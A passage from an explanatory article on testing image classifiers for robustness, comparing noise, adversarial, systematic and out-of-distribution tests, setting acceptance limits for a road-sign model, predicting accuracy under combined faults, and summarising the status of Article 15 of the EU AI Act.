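|---|---|---|---|
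| Ordinary | 0% | 49.8% | 16.4% |
| Single-step attacks | 0.01% | 88.9% | 59.9% |
| PGD | 45.8% | 95.3% | 77.0% |
| Reweighted | 32.5% | 95.5% | 80.6% |

The reweighted method scored about 13 points lower than PGD training under attack and less than 4 points higher under the stronger noise. Someone who compared only the noise scores would choose the reweighted model, which is easier to attack.

The second row shows that even adversarial training may not protect against attacks. The model was trained on attacks made with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. It was much more stable under noise than the ordinary model, but PGD fooled it on nearly every image. Single-step training also did not always improve stability. For a wider network on CIFAR-100, it raised stability from 25.5% to 39.2% at a noise scale of 0.1, but lowered it from 6.2% to 5.3% at 0.2.

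### From adversarial training to fog and low contrast

Training a model against attacks or noise can make it less accurate on input changes outside the adversarial budget. In Ford and colleagues' 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10, both kinds of training greatly reduced accuracy under severe fog and low contrast.

Learning to ignore noise can make a network worse at handling fog. Suppose a network learns to ignore brightness differences of less than 8 units, which makes it insensitive to weak noise and small attacks. It can still read a speed-limit sign whose digits differ from their background by 30 units. If fog then cuts that difference to a fifth, or 6 units, the network ignores the digits too. An ordinary network that still uses faint differences might read the sign.

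Other corruptions can give the opposite result, as they did for most of the medical image sets that Mouton and colleagues tested. Neither study shows how adversarial training affects today's large networks in fog, so testers who expect fog need to test for it.

A model that makes an error under an offset within the attacker's budget also fails the adversarial test. A correct answer under that offset does not guarantee that the model will pass, because the attacker can try any other permitted change.

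### Adversarial training and misleading cues

A model can fail on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs because it learned a spurious correlation, such as one between "speed limit 50" signs and nearby houses. Adversarial training could weaken or strengthen the model's reliance on the houses. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found that training against L2 changes increased reliance on spurious cues, and that training against L∞ changes did so when the spurious cue had the larger scale.

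Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions under which adversarial changes reduce this reliance instead. Their model has a core cue that always agrees with the label and a spurious cue that agrees with it in only part of the training data, such as 95%. Each cue has Gaussian noise around its average, and the classifier is linear.

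Adversarial training is hard to analyse directly because the attack changes whenever the classifier does. Wang and colleagues therefore used a simpler procedure:

1. Train a classifier on clean data.
2. Shift every training example once in the direction that most harms this classifier.
3. Train a second classifier on the shifted examples.
4. Compare the two classifiers on clean test data in which the spurious cue agrees with the label only half the time.

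Whether the second classifier does better depends on how easily each cue separates the classes. For a cue that is a single number, this is measured as the square of its average size divided by its variance. Suppose the digits on a "50" sign near houses give an average signal of 2 and the houses give a signal of 1, with equal variance. An L∞ attack with a limit of 0.5 reduces these to 1.5 and 0.5. The digits were twice as strong as the houses and are now three times as strong, so the second classifier relies on them more. If the houses start with the stronger signal, the same attack makes it rely more on the houses. The main calculations used a limit of 0.01, so this example exaggerates the effect.

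An L2 attack changes each cue in proportion to the weight the classifier gives it, so it weakens the dominant cue most. In the calculations and simulations, L2 changes did not consistently improve accuracy. L∞ changes improved accuracy over a broad range of conditions when the spurious correlation was moderate. When the correlation was very strong, they helped only if the core cue was easier to learn. If the spurious cue was easier to learn, both kinds of change could make the second classifier worse.

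Simulations with ordinary adversarial training, in which the attack changes at every step, gave similar results, but all the data were artificial and two-dimensional. In real photographs, cues can overlap and their separability is hard to measure, so Wang and colleagues' result can't be used to predict whether a particular adversarially trained network will do better or worse on out-of-distribution photographs. It does show that adversarial training alone is not evidence that a model has learned the right cue.

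### From corrupted files to photographs

Software corruptions are much easier to produce than new photographs, so it would be useful if they could predict how well a model performs in real conditions. Wei and colleagues, citing earlier studies, say that robustness to synthetic corruptions does not necessarily carry over evenly to natural changes. They tested this more specifically with 44 classifiers and photographs of ImageNet pictures displayed on screens and printed on paper.

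Each model's accuracy was first predicted on the photographs taken under mild conditions. The predictions were fitted to some groups of models and checked on a group left out of the fitting. A fair comparison has to use clean accuracy as the baseline, as effective robustness does.

| Information used for the prediction | Average error, screen | Average error, print |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 4.9 points | 6.6 points |
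| The same, plus results without and with synthetic corruption | 2.7 points | 3.0 points |

The additional information roughly halved the error. A tester still needs photographs and results for other models to fit such a prediction, and an average error of 3 points can be larger than the difference between two competing models. The photographs show familiar ImageNet pictures under new lighting and camera settings, so they provide no evidence about new places or new kinds of object, such as the signs of another country.

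### Choosing which images to photograph

Synthetic corruptions can also help a tester decide which images to photograph first. Wei and colleagues ranked each model's correctly classified pictures by its average probability for the true class over 18 corrupted versions (nine types of corruption, each at two severities). The table compares this ranking with two other ways of choosing 20% of the pictures, under all three grades of physical conditions:

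| Photographs | Random 20% | Lowest confidence on the clean picture | Lowest average under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, screen | 20% | 58% | 67% |
| Mild, print | 20% | 36% | 45% |
| Severe, screen | 20% | 24% | 25% |
| Severe, print | 20% | 25% | 27% |
| Extreme, screen | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Extreme, print | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Each percentage is the share of all failures that the tester would find. The ranking helps under mild conditions but hardly at all under severe or extreme ones. This is partly because about two thirds of the pictures failed under severe conditions, so even a perfect choice of 20% could find only about a third of the failures. For prints under extreme conditions, the ranking was also almost no better than chance.

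The corruption scores carried information about individual pictures beyond their class. When Wei and colleagues gave each picture the score of another picture from the same class, the area under the ROC curve for detecting failures under mild conditions fell from about 0.85 to 0.55 for screens and from 0.80 to 0.58 for prints, not far above chance. When they replaced the corruptions with 18 changes in geometry and brightness, they found only 60% of the failures on screens and 37% in print, little better than with confidence on the clean picture.

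A tester can save computation by using fewer corruptions. Six randomly chosen conditions kept an average of 81% of the improvement over clean confidence for screens and 92% for prints.

The ranking can't replace the physical test. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 pictures correctly but would fail on 360 of the printed versions. Photographing 200 at random would reveal about 72 failures. Photographing the 200 with the lowest clean confidence would reveal about 130, and the 200 with the lowest averages under corruption about 162. The last method finds the most failures but still misses the other 198 or so. It also overstates the failure rate, since 81% of the chosen pictures fail compared with 36% of all 1,000. To estimate that rate, the tester needs a separate random sample.

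### The evidence for each pair of tests

In the table, "gap" marks a direction that none of these studies tested.

| Tests | First to second | Second to first |
|---|---|---|
| Random and adversarial | No: models trained on noise had almost no resistance to strong attacks | Yes for stability, but lower clean accuracy can cancel the benefit |
| Random and systematic | Can hurt: training on noise lowered accuracy in fog and low contrast | Gap |
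| Random and OOD | Gap | Gap |
| Systematic and adversarial | Gap: a pass guarantees nothing, but an error within the budget is also an adversarial failure | Guaranteed within the same budget; mixed results beyond it |
| Systematic and OOD | Partial: synthetic corruptions helped to predict results on mild photographs of familiar pictures; gap for new places and objects | Gap |
| Adversarial and OOD | Artificial data only: the effect depends on the norm, the strength of the spurious correlation and which cue is easier to learn | Gap |

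## Turning the results into a decision to accept or reject a model

Passing one test rarely shows that a model would pass another, so developers need an acceptance limit for each kind of input change that will occur in use. They should set these limits before anyone runs the tests, because otherwise they can choose limits to fit the results.

### Setting the limits

To set a limit, the developers need to know which changes occur in service, how often, how large they are and how serious a failure would be. They can get much of this information from service records. For the road-sign model, calibration records might show that 18% of photographs come from cameras that are up to 10 brightness units too bright or too dark. The developers could then allow an error rate of at most 8% at any offset from −10 to +10.

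The harm from an error depends on which label is wrong and what the system does with it. Reading "50" as "40" makes a car slow down, while reading "stop" as "give way" can cause a collision. Suppose the developers give these errors harm scores of 1 and 100. A model that misreads the speed limit on 2% of photographs has an average harm score of 0.02 per photograph, while one that misreads a stop sign on only 0.5% has an average of 0.5, or 25 times as much.

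*On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes a procedure from Confiance.ai, a French research programme. The procedure requires setting in advance the largest tolerable deviation in the model's behaviour at a given strength of perturbation. If the model slightly exceeds this limit, the tester can weaken the perturbation until the model passes. This shows how strong a perturbation the model can tolerate, but it doesn't satisfy the original requirement. For example, if cameras drift by 10 units and the model passes only up to 6, the developers have to improve the model or calibrate the cameras more often.

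### The expected error of the road-sign model

Once the developers know how often each condition occurs, they can combine the error rates into one expected error. The figures here are invented:

| Condition | Share of photographs | Error rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80% | 1% | 0.80 points |
| Miscalibrated camera | 18% | 6% | 1.08 points |
| Unfamiliar sign | 2% | 30% | 0.60 points |
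| All | 100% | | 2.48% |

The model gets about 12 of every 500 signs wrong. Miscalibrated cameras cause 44% of these errors, although they take less than a fifth of the photographs.

Suppose the limit for the expected error is 3%. The error rates are estimates, so the tester should compare the limit with the upper end of a 95% interval. If the rates come from 5,000 normal photographs, 1,000 from miscalibrated cameras and 200 of unfamiliar signs, the interval is 2.48% ± 0.37 points. Its upper end, 2.85%, is below the limit. With a limit of 2.6%, the result would be inconclusive and the tester would need more photographs, especially from miscalibrated cameras, which account for about half of the variance. The interval is calculated as if the shares of 80%, 18% and 2% were exact, which they rarely are.

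A model can meet the limit on average error and still be unacceptable. The sign-reading model misreads almost a third of unfamiliar signs, so it would fail a separate 10% limit for that condition. The average also doesn't show how errors are spread across users. If the same 18% of cars have miscalibrated cameras all year, their drivers get six times the normal error rate every day.

Rejection isn't the only response to a failure. If better maintenance cut the share of photographs from miscalibrated cameras to 5%, the expected error would fall to 1.83% without any change to the model. The developers could also make the system abstain on unfamiliar signs, or sell it only where such signs are rare.

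### Why a single robustness score misleads

A small change in the weights can change which model has the lower expected error. Suppose a second model has an error rate of 2% on normal photographs, 2% with a miscalibrated camera and 30% on unfamiliar signs. Its expected error is 2.56%, slightly worse than the first model's 2.48%. If miscalibrated cameras took 20% of the photographs instead of 18%, and the share of normal photographs fell by two percentage points, the first model's expected error would rise to 2.58% and the second's would still be 2.56%.

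The weights in an expected error at least have a meaning, because they are frequencies that somebody can check. A score that averages the results of different tests has no such basis, and its ranking also depends on how the tester scales each result:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Stability under noise | 99% | 97% |
| Robust accuracy under attack | 40% | 45% |
| Plain average | 69.5 | 71.0 |
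| Average after stretching 95–100% stability to 0–100 | 60.0 | 42.5 |

Both scales are defensible. A 2-point difference in stability barely changes a plain average, even though model B fails three times as often under noise. The stretched scale turns the same difference into 40 points. Reporting each result next to its own limit removes the need to choose between the scales.

### A separate limit for attacks

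Developers can't include adversarial failures in the expected error unless they know what share of inputs attackers will alter, which the robustness test doesn't measure. Suppose the model mislabels half of the photographs that attackers alter. If attackers alter one photograph in 1,000, the expected error rises from 2.48% to 2.53%. If they alter one in ten, it rises to 7.23%.

Past records are a weak guide to future attacks because attackers adapt. Attacks can become common soon after an easy method is published, and attackers can target the signs that do the most harm when misread. The adversarial test therefore needs its own threshold, tied to a threat model. For example, the developers might require a robust accuracy of at least 60% at an L∞ budget of 4/255, under both AutoAttack and an attack adapted to the model. Even if the model passes, the measured accuracy is only an upper bound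 on its true robust accuracy.

### Faults that occur together

The table of expected errors puts every photograph in one row, but a miscalibrated camera can also photograph an unfamiliar sign. Camera faults such as blur and poor light can also occur together. The number of combinations to test grows quickly. Three faults, each at six levels including "none", give 216 combinations, and four faults give 1,296.

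Multiplying the results of single-fault tests can give the wrong accuracy for photographs with several faults. If a model is right on 90% of blurred, 80% of darkened and 70% of badly compressed photographs, this method gives an estimate of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% for photographs with all three faults. But it counts errors on clean photographs once for each fault. If a model is 80% accurate on clean photographs and two faults have no effect, the product is 64% when the true figure is 80%. The method also assumes that faults act independently, but they can interact. For example, a sign may be readable when a photograph is dark or out of focus, but not when it is both.

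Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TESTIFAI*, replace the multiplication with a model that learns from tests of one and two faults. For three faults, their TestifAI software works as follows:

1. The user chooses the faults and their levels.
2. The software runs the clean test, the 15 tests with one fault and the 75 tests with two.
3. It trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict from the fault levels whether the tested model will be right.
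4. The forest estimates accuracy for the 125 combinations of three faults.
5. The user can then ask for the average accuracy over any region, such as "strong blur with any darkness".

On one of the five tasks, which used 12,630 photographs of German road signs, skipping the 125 combinations cuts the number of model runs by 58%, from about 2.7 million to 1.1 million. The software can also stop a test early when successive batches of 100 inputs give nearly the same accuracy. Stopping early raised the reduction to between 62% and 83% on four of the tasks and made no difference on the fifth, which used text.

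Arif and colleagues ran all the combinations to check the predictions and reported an aggregate error of less than 7%. In the harshest region, where all three faults were at level 3 or above, the error reached 10.9 percentage points on one task. Over 90% of the errors for single combinations were within 10 points, but that count includes combinations the forest had trained on. If all the larger errors were among the combinations it had not trained on, up to 17% of those combinations could have errors above 10 points.

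The direction of an error in predicted accuracy matters because an overestimate can lead to accepting a bad model. The paper subtracts the true accuracy from the predicted one, so a positive error is an overestimate, although the paper calls it pessimistic.

A tester should test a combination of faults directly if its predicted accuracy is close to the limit. When predictions can be wrong by as much as 11 points, a prediction of 93% gives little assurance that the model meets a limit of 90%. Direct tests are also needed for combinations where failure would have serious consequences, and for faults that may interact only when three occur together. Suppose a model can recognise a sign from its colour, its shape or its lettering, and each of three faults removes one of these cues. The model may pass every test with two faults but fail when all three occur. Arif and colleagues recommend adding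 some direct tests of three faults where such interactions are likely, and found that even a modest number improved the predictions.

People should also look at the combined images, because several mild faults together can make a sign unreadable. In the TestifAI experiments, an automatic measure of image quality did not reliably separate recognisable images from unrecognisable ones, which could have equal scores. The method doesn't apply to gradient attacks, which have no meaningful set of levels.

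### What European law requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers have to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article sets no numerical limit and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

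These rules do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through an amendment, which the Official Journal of the European Union published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The new dates depend on why a system counts as high-risk:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as certain systems for hiring, education and law enforcement
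- 2 August 2028 for systems in products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I

Even then, Article 15 would mostly not apply to a road-sign model in a car, because the Act leaves products under Section B of Annex I largely to their own sector's laws, and Section B lists the EU's approval rules for motor vehicles. Corresponding requirements are to be added to those laws later.

Under the amendment text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on digital products. Providers still have to show that the system is accurate and robust.

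Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail, and a system that follows them is legally presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard and were still developing the rest. The Spanish site Ingenieros.es, in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), identifies it as EN 18286:2026. That standard concerns quality management, so it gives no limits for a robustness test. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how the standards are developed, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

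The international ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with robustness directly, but only for neural networks. Tamponi and colleagues described its state in November 2025:

| Part | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods | adopted in Europe as a technical report |
| 2 | formal methods, which give mathematical proofs | not adopted as a European standard |
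| 3 | adversarial robustness and distribution shift | planned |

### Common or context-specific limits

Tamponi and colleagues argue that general standards cannot specify what a robust system must withstand, because that depends on the system's use, data and model type. They compare two medical imaging networks. Researchers tested one, which detects kidney cancer in tissue slides, against six kinds of adversarial attack. They trained the other, which detects signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, on images from Chinese patients and tested it on images from American ones. A single test prescribed for both networks would have missed the main risk to one of them.

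The Commission's Joint Research Centre prefers a small number of requirements for all sectors, with special provisions only where strictly necessary. Common rules are easier to maintain and make results comparable. They also leave a provider less room to choose a lenient limit for its own product. Similarly, according to the July 2026 amendment, timely standards reduce the risk that countries interpret the same requirement differently.

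These arguments support a common procedure more strongly than common thresholds, because the acceptable error rate depends on how the model is used. Tamponi and colleagues propose a layered system, with shared terms and principles at the top and specific perturbations, tests and thresholds for each field below. They also propose a repository of recommended methods that providers could help update. A common rule could also require every provider to state its thresholds and the reasons for them before testing.

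### What a test report should contain

A reader should be able to repeat the test and recalculate the result. The example entries are for the road-sign model:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | file checksum and release date |
| Preprocessing | image size, brightness correction |
| Data | 5,000 photographs, with dates, places and who checked the labels |
| Perturbation code and settings | code version, order of the faults, offsets of −10 to +10 units |
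| Budget | L∞ 4/255 |
| Number of draws | 100 per photograph, fixed in advance; average or worst draw |
| Attack strength | access to the model, steps, restarts, queries and any adapted attack |
| Denominator | all 5,000 photographs, or the 4,950 that the model first got right |
| Intervals | 95%, with the method of calculation |
| Subgroup results | errors for each sign, by day and at night |

The report should give the order in which the faults were applied, because blurring a compressed picture produces a different image from compressing a blurred one. It should also list the limits, when the developers set them, and every test the model failed.

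Such a report contains more than some official documents call for. appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the AI Act's technical documentation must describe the metrics used to measure accuracy. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance checklist, includes questions about whether the provider has documented error rates and limits and whether it has recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. A provider could answer yes to both without stating the budget or the denominator.

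### When to test again

Retraining a model or compressing it to run on a smaller chip can move its decision boundary everywhere, so the tester needs to repeat all the tests even if clean accuracy stays the same. A new lens or new exposure software requires new tests of noise and systematic faults, and a launch in another country requires new photographs with checked labels. If researchers publish a stronger attack, the tester can rerun the adversarial test alone.

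Sometimes the decision can be updated by recalculating the expected error, without new tests. If service records show that miscalibrated cameras now take 30% of the photographs, with 68% normal and 2% unfamiliar, the measured error rates still hold but the expected error rises to 3.08%. The unchanged model would then exceed its 3% limit.

A high-risk system that is on the EU market before the new dates generally doesn't have to meet Article 15 unless its design changes significantly, in which case the provider must comply in full. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.
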